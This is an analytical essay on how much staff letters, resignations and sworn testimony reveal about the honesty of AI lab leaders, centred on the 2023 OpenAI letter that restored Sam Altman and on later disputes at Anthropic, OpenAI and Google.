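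In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 companies are committing fraud. Suppose a warning sign, such as a sudden drop in ratings, appears at 40% of the fraudulent companies and 20% of the honest ones. These rates are invented and probably overstate how well such signs distinguish the two groups. The sign would appear at 40 fraudulent companies and 180 honest ones, so the chance of fraud at a flagged company would rise from 10% to 18%. An auditor would have good reason to look harder at that company, but the sign would be weak grounds for accusing anyone. At companies without the sign, the chance of fraud would fall only to about 8%.

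### The average and the few

Average staff opinion is least useful when only a few people know about the misconduct. If ten people at a company of 5,000 discover a fraud and each lowers their rating from five stars to one, the average falls by less than a hundredth of a star. Excellent ratings at an AI lab would show that its staff like their pay, their colleagues and perhaps their bosses, but the ratings would be almost as high if the chief executive had recently lied to the board and few employees knew.

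The ten reviews themselves might be much more revealing. Campbell and Shang found that their score was not simply a proxy for star ratings, so the text contains information that the stars leave out. But words like "favoritism" describe what a company is like to work for. A review claiming that managers had deleted failed tests would be different, because somebody could check the claim by looking for the tests. Someone with a grudge could also invent such a claim, and readers of an anonymous review would have little way to tell whether it was true. The review would mainly be useful as a tip for somebody with access to the records.

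### What people who leave AI labs complain about

Whether a researcher's public resignation from an AI lab is evidence that the leaders can't be trusted, as people often assume, depends on the complaint. If the researcher says that the leaders lied, that is evidence of misconduct. A researcher who complains that they are moving too fast may be right, but is disputing a strategy that the leaders mostly pursue in the open.

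*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports former employees' accounts of why seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. According to these accounts, the founders mainly felt that OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and weren't trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some of the former employees said personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. Doubting leaders' trustworthiness comes closer to accusing them of dishonesty than disagreeing with them about safety does, but it is still a judgement of character, and outsiders can't do much with it without examples.

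In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems smarter than humans, resigned within hours of each other. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The complaint about computing power is more useful than the one about priorities, because anyone with the records could check it against OpenAI's public promise to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Giving the team less would be misconduct only if OpenAI had falsely claimed to be keeping the promise.

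When Sutskever left OpenAI, he said he was confident that it would build safe and beneficial AI under its leaders. But in 2023 he had sent board members a private memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, as he later confirmed under oath. An outsider who relied on his farewell would have badly misjudged what he had thought of Altman. Departing employees have many reasons to be gracious, including friendships and shares they still own, and in 2024 many people leaving OpenAI also had exit agreements to worry about.

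In February 2026, safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He didn't name any specific incidents, so readers could take this as anything from a serious accusation to a remark about human nature. Zoë Hitzig gave a clear reason for leaving OpenAI, its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, but every user could see that policy.

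When critics resign, as they did at Alameda in 2018, the company also has fewer people left who would be suspicious of its leaders' later conduct.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation has been the most widely read so far. On 8 September 2026, the 27-year-old researcher announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and said that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. They also set off a flood of messages inside Anthropic, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026).

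Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sets out Coxon's argument more carefully than most. Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the companies, though he didn't call it fake. He thought researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

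He was objecting to a race that everyone knows about, not reporting misconduct, though the press called him a whistleblower. He told Mills (2026), in an interview for *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure would lead it to do later.

That concession is some of the better evidence in the leaders' favour. Coxon had just quit in protest, so he had every reason to give an example of Anthropic cutting corners if he knew of one. But he had been there for only four months, researching the early stages of model training. He might easily have missed a misleading safety report, and he would almost certainly have missed a lie to investors.

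Coxon also gave up all his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, because no shares vested until staff had been there for six. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, and had presumably kept their shares. Giving up the money is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but it doesn't make him any better informed. He still owned shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, though this probably didn't influence him much, since he criticised both companies.

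He did make a claim about honesty, writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If so, they have been understating their fears to the public.

Some of Coxon's colleagues more or less confirmed that the fear was real. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes two who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising AI systems, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building.

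Anthropic's own prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan. That makes it hard to accuse the company of hiding the danger, even if executives sound calmer in interviews than they do in private.

The endorsements show that Anthropic's staff can publicly agree with someone who has just denounced the company, even as it prepares to list its shares. This is a strength, and it makes fear a less likely explanation for any silence about strategy. The endorsements are weaker evidence about what would happen to an employee who accused Amodei of lying, since Amodei largely agreed with Coxon. Curi also reports that elite researchers have enormous leverage over their employers, but an accountant who found something odd in the revenue figures would have less.

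Critics quoted by VandeHei and Allen worry instead that the labs talk up the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that suits them. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt, and the fact that he lost his shares supports his denial. A warning of doom could help or hurt employees who still own shares, depending on how investors react. VandeHei and Allen call the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

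### The argument over whether Anthropic is trustworthy

The fullest public argument about Anthropic's honesty started in November 2025, when Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on the risks of AI, published *Anthropic is untrustworthy*. He addressed it largely to people who worked at the company or were thinking of joining. His main claims were these:

- Leaders gave early investors, staff and others the impression that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and later released models that did.
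- They dropped or weakened safety commitments, sometimes quietly.
- They lobbied to stop or water down regulation that employees of all the major labs had publicly supported.
- They chose governance and investors that were unlikely to hold up under pressure.

Only some of this would be misconduct. Lobbying is legal, and weak governance is a matter of judgement. The first claim is the most serious, because people may have invested or taken jobs because of what the leaders told them. But it would be deception only if the leaders didn't mean what they said at the time, or let people go on believing it after they had changed their minds.

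Samin also argued that Anthropic is under pressure to appear to share its employees' values, because it needs their talent and loyalty. Dishonest leaders of a lab full of idealists would have to fool their staff first, whereas an ordinary fraudster mainly has to fool investors. The staff's trust would then be a result of the deception. Samin hasn't shown that Anthropic's leaders did this, but staff can't refute it by saying that they trust their leaders.

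Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" and that it was worth collecting them. But he thought Samin's post was designed more to lower trust in Anthropic than to understand it. He said leaders sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and he wanted Samin to say whether he was comparing Anthropic with other labs, with companies in general or with some ideal. Ngo had about two-thirds of his net worth in OpenAI shares, so he had no obvious financial reason to defend its rival. Samin replied that a simple verdict is sometimes accurate, and asked critics to point out any specific claim that was wrong or unfair.

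Another commenter thought it was a mistake to speak of trusting a company at all, because its executives, staff, directors and investors want different things. He still thought that most of Anthropic's staff trust it too much, and that many had become worse at understanding AI risk by taking its leaders at their word.

On Samin's first claim, he wrote that the leaders had been "either dishonest or negligently-bad-at-self-modeling" about whether they would push the frontier, though he thought it was probably good that they had. Conceding a fault in people whose decision he approved of makes him more convincing than a critic who disliked everything about the company. His statement doesn't settle whether they deceived people or failed to predict their own behaviour, and only deception would be misconduct.

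A third person replied that outsiders can reasonably distrust a company without distrusting anyone in it, just as they can doubt that a democracy will keep its promises without thinking its citizens dishonest. This explains a good deal of the disagreement between staff and critics. Employees who defend Anthropic are usually vouching for people they know, while critics usually want to know whether the company will keep its promises. It could break them even if everyone in it is honest, for instance because competition makes them too expensive to keep.

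People who know Anthropic well and think a coordinated deception of its staff is very implausible may be right, and their view deserves some weight. But it is a judgment about their leaders' character. Their testimony would be stronger evidence if they described something they had seen that dishonest leaders would not have allowed.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and has publicly argued in its favor, shows how hard it can be to weigh an insider's word. The commenter who thought that staff trust the company too much also recommended his notes on trusting AI companies. In the discussion headed *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a reader felt that the conduct Samin described weakened Karnofsky's justifications and those of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Outsiders can judge an argument for Anthropic's strategy without trusting the person who makes it, but Karnofsky's opinion of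 the leaders' honesty is harder to use. He probably knows more about their intentions than almost any other employee, but he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, which gives him a stronger reason than almost anyone has to think well of them.

The argument was still unsettled a year later, in October 2026, when critics were discussing a leaked draft of an AI bill that Anthropic had written. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also credited the company with making real sacrifices to take bold stands, and with a safety culture that was relatively strong but, in his view, inadequate. The former employees who spoke to Nolan said Anthropic had at times struggled to keep that culture as it grew, while a spokesperson said the company remained true to its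 vision.

### What makes testimony informative

Testimony from staff is worth most when the speaker has direct knowledge, makes a claim that somebody could check, and has something to lose by making it. In his reply to Coxon, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. This is strong testimony because he leads the relevant research, the company could prove him wrong by producing a plan, and the admission was embarrassing for his employer. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", which is much weaker testimony. He may well be right about that too, but nobody can check it, he risked nothing by saying it, and he would probably believe it even if an executive he rarely met was misleading the board.

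Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. This fails the first test because he is passing on other people's opinions. It is also a forecast, and has little to do with the leaders' honesty.

Testimony from an employee who has checked the facts can be much stronger evidence than testimony from one who simply trusts the leaders. Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider is 80% sure that a lab's published safety report includes every failed test. An engineer in another department says she trusts the leaders to publish everything. If she would say so 95% of the time when the report is complete and 90% of the time when it isn't, her statement raises the outsider's confidence to only 81%. Now suppose one of the testers says she compared her own results with the report and found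 nothing missing. If she would say that 90% of the time when the report is complete, and 20% of the time when it isn't (because she overlooked something or is lying), the outsider's confidence rises to about 95%.

Neel Nanda's disclosure of his secret non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic is an example of the more reliable kind of testimony. He had read the document, anyone with a copy could check what he said, and he was correcting a co-founder's milder account.

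An OpenAI employee, arguing online that neither of the labs under discussion was untrustworthy, wrote that people at OpenAI were very much aware of how much trust users place in them when they share their data. As an example of how plans change, he said OpenAI had once expected never to have more than 200 employees, but added that this was before his time. He was more careful than many people who vouch for their employers to say what he hadn't seen himself. But he was describing his colleagues' state of mind, and somebody who wanted to know whether OpenAI protects users' data would learn more from one engineer who could describe who has access to it.

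A current employee who criticises the leaders probably means it, because she is risking her job. Her praise is weaker evidence of what she thinks, since it carries no risk and may please her manager. Praise is more convincing from somebody who left on bad terms, as Coxon did, or who has sold her shares and gone to work elsewhere.

Many people who follow AI safety have friends at the labs and rely on what those friends tell them. They could learn more by asking about particular events. A friend on a safety team could say whether she has ever compared a published report with the results she saw, whether a leader has told staff one thing and the public another, and what happened to the last person who raised a complaint. If she has never looked into any of these, her confidence in the leaders is based on much the same public record that outsiders can read.

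## The letter that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI

Since OpenAI's staff demanded Sam Altman's return in November 2023, several people who worked closely with him have testified under oath about his honesty. Their testimony lets outsiders compare the staff's public loyalty with what senior insiders were telling the board in private, which is rarely possible.

### Five days in November

The board announced the dismissal on Friday 17 November. OpenAI (2023) said a board review had found that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this made it harder for the board to do its job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as chairman and soon resigned. That left four directors: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders who held no shares in the company,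 Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

The directors didn't say what Altman had been less than candid about. Four days later they had still given no further reason, according to *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023).

By Saturday, OpenAI's investors were planning a campaign to reverse the decision. Fortune (2023) relayed a report that the board had agreed in principle to resign, then wavered and missed a 5 pm deadline for avoiding mass resignations. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Her point was defensible, since OpenAI's mission is to make advanced AI benefit humanity, which doesn't require the company to survive. But it was alarming for employees to hear from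 a director, and the staff letter quoted it against the board.

On Sunday, Murati told a director that she planned to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Soon afterwards Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, said it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI unit, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Microsoft also promised jobs to any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them.

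The letter came out on Monday. Its signers told the directors to resign and reinstate both men, and said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. Early reports, such as one from Gulf News, gave about 500 signatures from 770 employees. The count had passed 730 when *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* appeared later that day, and it reached 747 by evening, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*.

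Sutskever signed the letter, although he was a director and it demanded his resignation. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* recounts that he had told staff the night before that Altman would definitely not return. On Monday he wrote that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions.

The remaining directors were at first willing to see whether employees would really quit, but late on Tuesday they agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a technology executive whom the letter had suggested, and the economist Larry Summers. Hetzner (2023) concluded in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* that the staff's threat to leave had reversed the dismissal, and that Microsoft's job guarantee had forced the board to give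 in.

### What the signers knew and what they could lose

Most of the signers knew little more about the board's reasons than the public did. According to PYMNTS, they complained in the letter that the directors had given no evidence for their allegations, even though senior managers had tried to address the board's concerns. They said they were "unable to work for or with people that lack competence, judgement and care". They did not say that Altman had been honest with the board, and very few of them could have known whether he had.

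They also didn't know that Sutskever had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman, or that Murati had supplied most of the evidence in it. Most of them presumably didn't know that the directors had briefly discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic that weekend and letting Anthropic's leaders take over.

The employees' financial stake was much clearer. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the sale was due to end at the beginning of December and that the buyers hadn't yet sent the money. Mathews (2023) wrote in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that the deal would probably collapse without Altman.

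In April, an earlier tender offer had valued the company at $29 billion. Ignoring any new shares issued since, an employee whose stake was worth $500,000 in April could now expect nearly $1.5 million for it. If OpenAI fell apart, she might get nothing. Some investors were already considering writing down their holdings to zero, though this may have been partly to put pressure on the board.

Microsoft had verbally agreed to match what OpenAI paid its employees, but staff doubted that it would match their equity, according to a summary by Best of AI. Altman's return to OpenAI therefore suited most employees best, and the letter was the obvious way to bring it about.

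Signing also carried little risk. The letter said that signers might leave, so signing didn't commit anyone to resigning. If the board gave in, a signer would keep her job and her shares, while anyone who had refused would be one of the few who hadn't backed the returning chief executive. If the board held out and most staff left, anyone who stayed out of the letter would own shares in a company with hardly any employees. Even an employee who privately thought Altman was dishonest could quickly have reasoned this way and signed.

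### What emerged about the board's reasons

Toner gave the first detailed account from the board in a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied to the directors outright. For example, she said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection.

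By then the new board had commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. It found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the directors had acted within their authority but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable and without a full inquiry, and that concerns about product safety, finances or statements to investors hadn't led to their decision.

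The summary doesn't establish that Altman was honest, though his supporters often treat it as if it did. A chief executive could mislead the directors in ways that don't oblige them to dismiss him. The full report may show whether Altman misled them, but outsiders can't read it.

More evidence came from Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI and Altman of betraying the company's nonprofit purpose. Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains much of his testimony. He confirmed that his memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs" and setting them against one another. He had thought Altman should be fired, and had been considering it for at least a year. He sent the memo only to the outside directors, using a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because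 he expected Altman to make the discussions go away if he learned of them.

The same testimony weakens the memo as evidence. Sutskever said most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had also relied on her for claims about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs, and hadn't checked those claims with the people involved. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He couldn't say whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model central to one accusation, had gone through OpenAI's safety board. He still believed what he had written, but said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

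Murati does have first-hand knowledge about that accusation. Jurors saw her recorded testimony in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she testified Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board. A lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, and she answered "no". *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she was also worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

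Toner also testified by video. She said Altman was dismissed for a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than for any single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

Altman denies being dishonest. He told the jury, also under oath, that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) quotes him as saying "I was not trying to deceive the board" and reports that he attributed the dispute partly to misunderstandings. Taylor, now OpenAI's chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright with him and the other current directors.

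The table separates sworn evidence from the rest.

| Claim | Who made it | Under oath? | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review | Murati | Yes | First-hand |
| Altman lied to executives and set them against one another | Sutskever | Yes | Partly first-hand, largely from Murati |
| Altman's honesty with the board and resistance to oversight led to his dismissal | Toner | Yes | First-hand |
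| The board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter | Toner | No, in a podcast | First-hand |
| Altman's conduct didn't require the board to remove him | WilmerHale, in OpenAI's summary | No | Documents and interviews |
| Altman wasn't trying to deceive the board | Altman | Yes | First-hand |
| Altman has been forthright with the current board | Taylor | Yes | First-hand, for the period after the dismissal |

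None of these witnesses is neutral. Murati and Sutskever both run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, and Altman had lost patience with Toner before she voted to dismiss him. But Sutskever also had a lot to lose by damaging OpenAI's chief executive. He testified that his shares in the company were worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

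The jury had to decide whether OpenAI had wronged Musk, not whether Altman had misled his directors in 2023. The evidence that he was sometimes untruthful with senior colleagues is now fairly strong, because Murati describes a specific occasion and could be prosecuted if she were lying about it. The public evidence that he deliberately deceived the board is weaker, since it comes mostly from former directors, and Altman contradicts them.

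### Why people signed

Trust in Altman probably doesn't fully explain why staff signed the letter. Many of them liked him, and some had joined OpenAI because of him, which is unsurprising since he had said earlier that year that he still approved every hire himself. But Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. Sutskever could have misjudged the mood, but he had worked there for eight years and would probably have noticed if nearly everybody had been devoted to Altman.

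The claim that this trust was informed is even harder to defend. Murati and Sutskever both signed, although they had given the board its evidence against Altman and knew more about its case than almost any other signer, so a person could evidently believe that Altman lied to his executives and still want him back. Murati signed first, according to an account of journalist Karen Hao's book in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

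Murati explained at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Sutskever gave the same reason in court, testifying that he didn't think the company would survive unless he backed Altman's return, as Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*. Observer reports that he called his support for Altman's return a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

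Anger at the board has the most direct support, because it was the subject of the letter. The directors had removed a successful chief executive without warning and wouldn't explain why. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour and called the dismissal "amateur city". Shear, whom the board had chosen, promised to investigate how it had handled the dismissal. Sutskever now says the process was rushed, the board was inexperienced and some of its legal advice was poor.

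An employee might also have reasonably inferred from the board's silence that it had no good evidence, and the directors alone were to blame for that. But the inference could have been wrong, because the board had a reason to withhold even good evidence. Publishing it would probably have revealed that it came from Murati, who was running the company when the dismissal was announced.

There is also good evidence that money was a motive, although most of it is anonymous. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* reports that one person told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Another former employee, who had signed the letter, later told a journalist that colleagues had talked repeatedly about how the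 dismissal would affect the tender offer. This person added that many of them didn't really trust Altman and thought the choice was to sign or let the company die.

In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that there was no support for the "outrageous" claim that employees had acted purely for their financial stakes. The lawyers are probably right that money wasn't the only motive. Sutskever, for one, testified that he hadn't been worried about losing his equity, although his lawyer stopped him from saying how much it was worth. Employees can care about their shares, their colleagues and their work, and they would have lost all three if OpenAI had collapsed.

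Finally, some people signed because everyone else was signing. Wccftech reports that pressure to sign came up in Business Insider's interviews. Someone later wrote that several signers he knew had felt overwhelming pressure to sign a letter they didn't fully support. He guessed that such signers were a minority, but pointed out that people who sign out of fear are unlikely to tell anyone they don't know well.

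The speed of the signing fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it. The last 250 or so people to sign could see that about two-thirds of the company had already signed. They may also have signed later because they woke up later, since it was Monday morning in California after an exhausting weekend.

The mix of motives probably varied a lot from person to person. Anger and fear for the company look like the most important, because they explain why even Murati and Sutskever signed. An outsider couldn't tell a signer's motive from the signature, and the signature would have been good evidence that Altman was honest only if the motive was informed trust.

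### What the letter was worth as evidence

Suppose an outsider in November 2023 thought Altman was equally likely to have been honest with the board or to have misled it. How much the letter should have changed her mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the letter was if he had been honest than if he had misled the board.

If Altman was honest, nearly all employees would very likely sign, so 90% seems a fair probability. The probability should also be high if he had misled the board, because most employees would have known nothing about the deception. They would still have seen a sudden dismissal with no explanation, and the share sale and the Microsoft offer would have been the same. If that probability is 70%, the ratio of the two is about 1.3, and her estimate of the probability that he was honest rises from 50% to 56%.

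These figures are invented, so the table shows some others, along with a few things that could have happened instead. Every row starts from 50%.

| Observation | Probability if he was honest with the board | Probability if he had misled it | Ratio | New estimate that he was honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly everyone signs | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 56% |
| Nearly everyone signs, at a company where staff can't detect such deception at all | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
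| Nearly everyone signs, at a company where staff usually would detect it | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| Many people refuse to sign | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 25% |
| Two senior executives privately tell the board that he is dishonest | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% |
| An executive who knows the facts publicly rebuts the board's complaints one by one | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% |

People who found the letter convincing had roughly the third row in mind. That row applies only if most employees could know what Altman told his directors, and they had no way of knowing that.

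An outsider's view of Altman's honesty should depend more on what they believed before the letter than on the letter itself. With a likelihood ratio of 1.3, somebody 80% sure that he was honest should have moved to 84%, and somebody 20% sure should have moved to 24%.

A mass refusal to sign would have been more informative than the letter, because everyone was under so much pressure to sign that a few hundred holdouts would presumably have had a strong reason. About two dozen people didn't sign. Some may have had serious doubts about Altman and others could have been on holiday, but outsiders don't know their reasons.

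The more than 700 signatures weren't independent evidence that Altman was honest. If they had been, and each had a ratio of only 1.01, then 700 of them would have given a combined ratio of about 1,000 (1.01⁷⁰⁰), and the outsider should have been 99.9% sure of his honesty. But the signers had read the same short statement from the board, faced the same deadline for the same share sale, and could see one another's names, so the 700th signature gave an outsider almost no evidence that the first 100 hadn't.

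The private complaints from Murati and Sutskever are much stronger evidence than the letter, and they count against Altman. They should be treated as one observation, because Sutskever's memo relied so heavily on Murati. With the figures in the table, the complaints and the letter together lower the estimated probability that Altman was honest with the board to 24%. But executives fall out at honest companies too, and Murati's complaints were mainly about how Altman treated his executives. If such complaints reach the boards of honest leaders 25% of the time, the combined estimate is 45%. Either way, someone who knew about both the letter and the complaints should have been less confident in Altman than someone who knew about neither.

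The board could have made the letter far more informative by publishing its reasons. Employees who had witnessed the events in the memo could then have confirmed or disputed its account. If 747 people had still signed, and some had shown that particular accusations were false, Altman's supporters would have had a strong case.

### What the letter did

The letter was weak evidence about Altman's honesty, but it was probably the most effective exercise of power by the staff of any AI lab so far. OpenAI had set up its nonprofit board so that it could dismiss the chief executive even when investors objected. Investors objected for a weekend without changing the board's decision, but the directors gave in about a day and a half after the staff threatened to leave.

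The threat to leave worked even though many of the people making it didn't want to carry it out. The directors couldn't tell how many would go until they had gone. Microsoft's offer meant that anyone who left would have a new job immediately. OpenAI's value depended almost entirely on its employees, so they could take most of it with them.

Until that weekend, staff had worked as a check in the way optimists hope they will. Two senior employees saw conduct they thought was wrong and told the board, which alone had the authority to act and did so. All four conditions held, whether or not the board's decision was wise. Then the rest of the staff, who hadn't seen the evidence, reversed that decision. They stopped the board from controlling the chief executive, although employees are usually expected to step in when a board fails to do so.

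The employees didn't do this alone. Fortune's reporter understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter. Other reporting credits the drafting to a group of longtime employees who had the most influence and money at stake, and both accounts may be true. According to WIRED, Nadella testified that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors for the new board and vetoed at least two. He described their input as suggestions and denied demanding Altman's return.

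The directors could have reduced the staff's motive to fight by waiting a few weeks, until the share sale had closed, but they had some reason to hurry. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting for a time when a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman, and that he and Altman had recently discussed Toner's possible departure from the board. If she had left first, that majority might have been lost.

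The directors might also have won if Murati had stood by them. She was the interim chief executive, staff respected her, and she could have told them what she had told the board. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realising that her own choice would decide it.

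## Open letters by staff about military use and the pace of AI

Staff at the big AI labs signed several more open letters in 2026. These were about what the companies should do, while the letter that brought back Sam Altman was about who should run OpenAI. Whether such a letter is evidence about the leaders depends first on what the leaders wanted. Staff can defend their leaders, as OpenAI's did in 2023, or oppose them, as hundreds of Google's AI researchers did in April 2026 when they asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. They can also ask somebody else, usually a government, for something their leaders want too.

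Letters that oppose a lab's leaders are the riskiest to sign, so they are the best evidence that signers mean what they sign. When staff and leaders want the same thing, a signature can't show whether the employee would stand up to the leaders.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI labs to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused unless its contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and in late February staff at those two companies published the open letter *We Will Not Be Divided*. It asked the companies' leaders to stand together and "continue to refuse" permission for the two uses Anthropic had ruled out.

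The signers thought the Pentagon was making each company afraid that the other would give in. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reports that they wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The letter was a sensible response, because a company has much less reason to refuse a contract if a rival will take it the next day. But the employees could only tell each other what they wanted, and couldn't commit their employers to anything.

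By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the letter. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* soon reported over 450 signers, about half of them named. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March. The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, party or advocacy group, verified that the signers worked at the two companies. The anonymous signatures would have been worth very little without that check. Even 900 signers were well under 1% of the combined workforce, since Google's parent company alone employed nearly 200,000 people.

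### What the companies did next

On Friday 27 February, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed that day, and within hours OpenAI had its own deal.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI work, and that it rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. But the published extract of the agreement lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", and bars the models from independently directing weapons only where law or policy already requires human control. On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. Altman later apologised for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic".

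The signers therefore couldn't easily tell whether they had won. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". The company wouldn't release the whole contract, and its head of national security wrote that she didn't feel obliged to share its language, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't neutral, but readers can see for themselves that most of the contract is unpublished.

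Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, gave The Intercept two possible explanations. OpenAI might know that its red lines are fake, which he thought would be dishonest, or it might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon, which would be unskilful. Only the first would be misconduct rather than bad judgement. Lawyers and executives who had read the contract and followed the negotiations could probably tell which explanation was right. Most of the 900 people who signed the letter couldn't, and signing it gave them no right to find out.

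Google's staff had even less success. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported their letter on Monday 27 April. Google signed its deal at 4 pm that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, but the company told staff that it "proudly" works with the military and would continue to.

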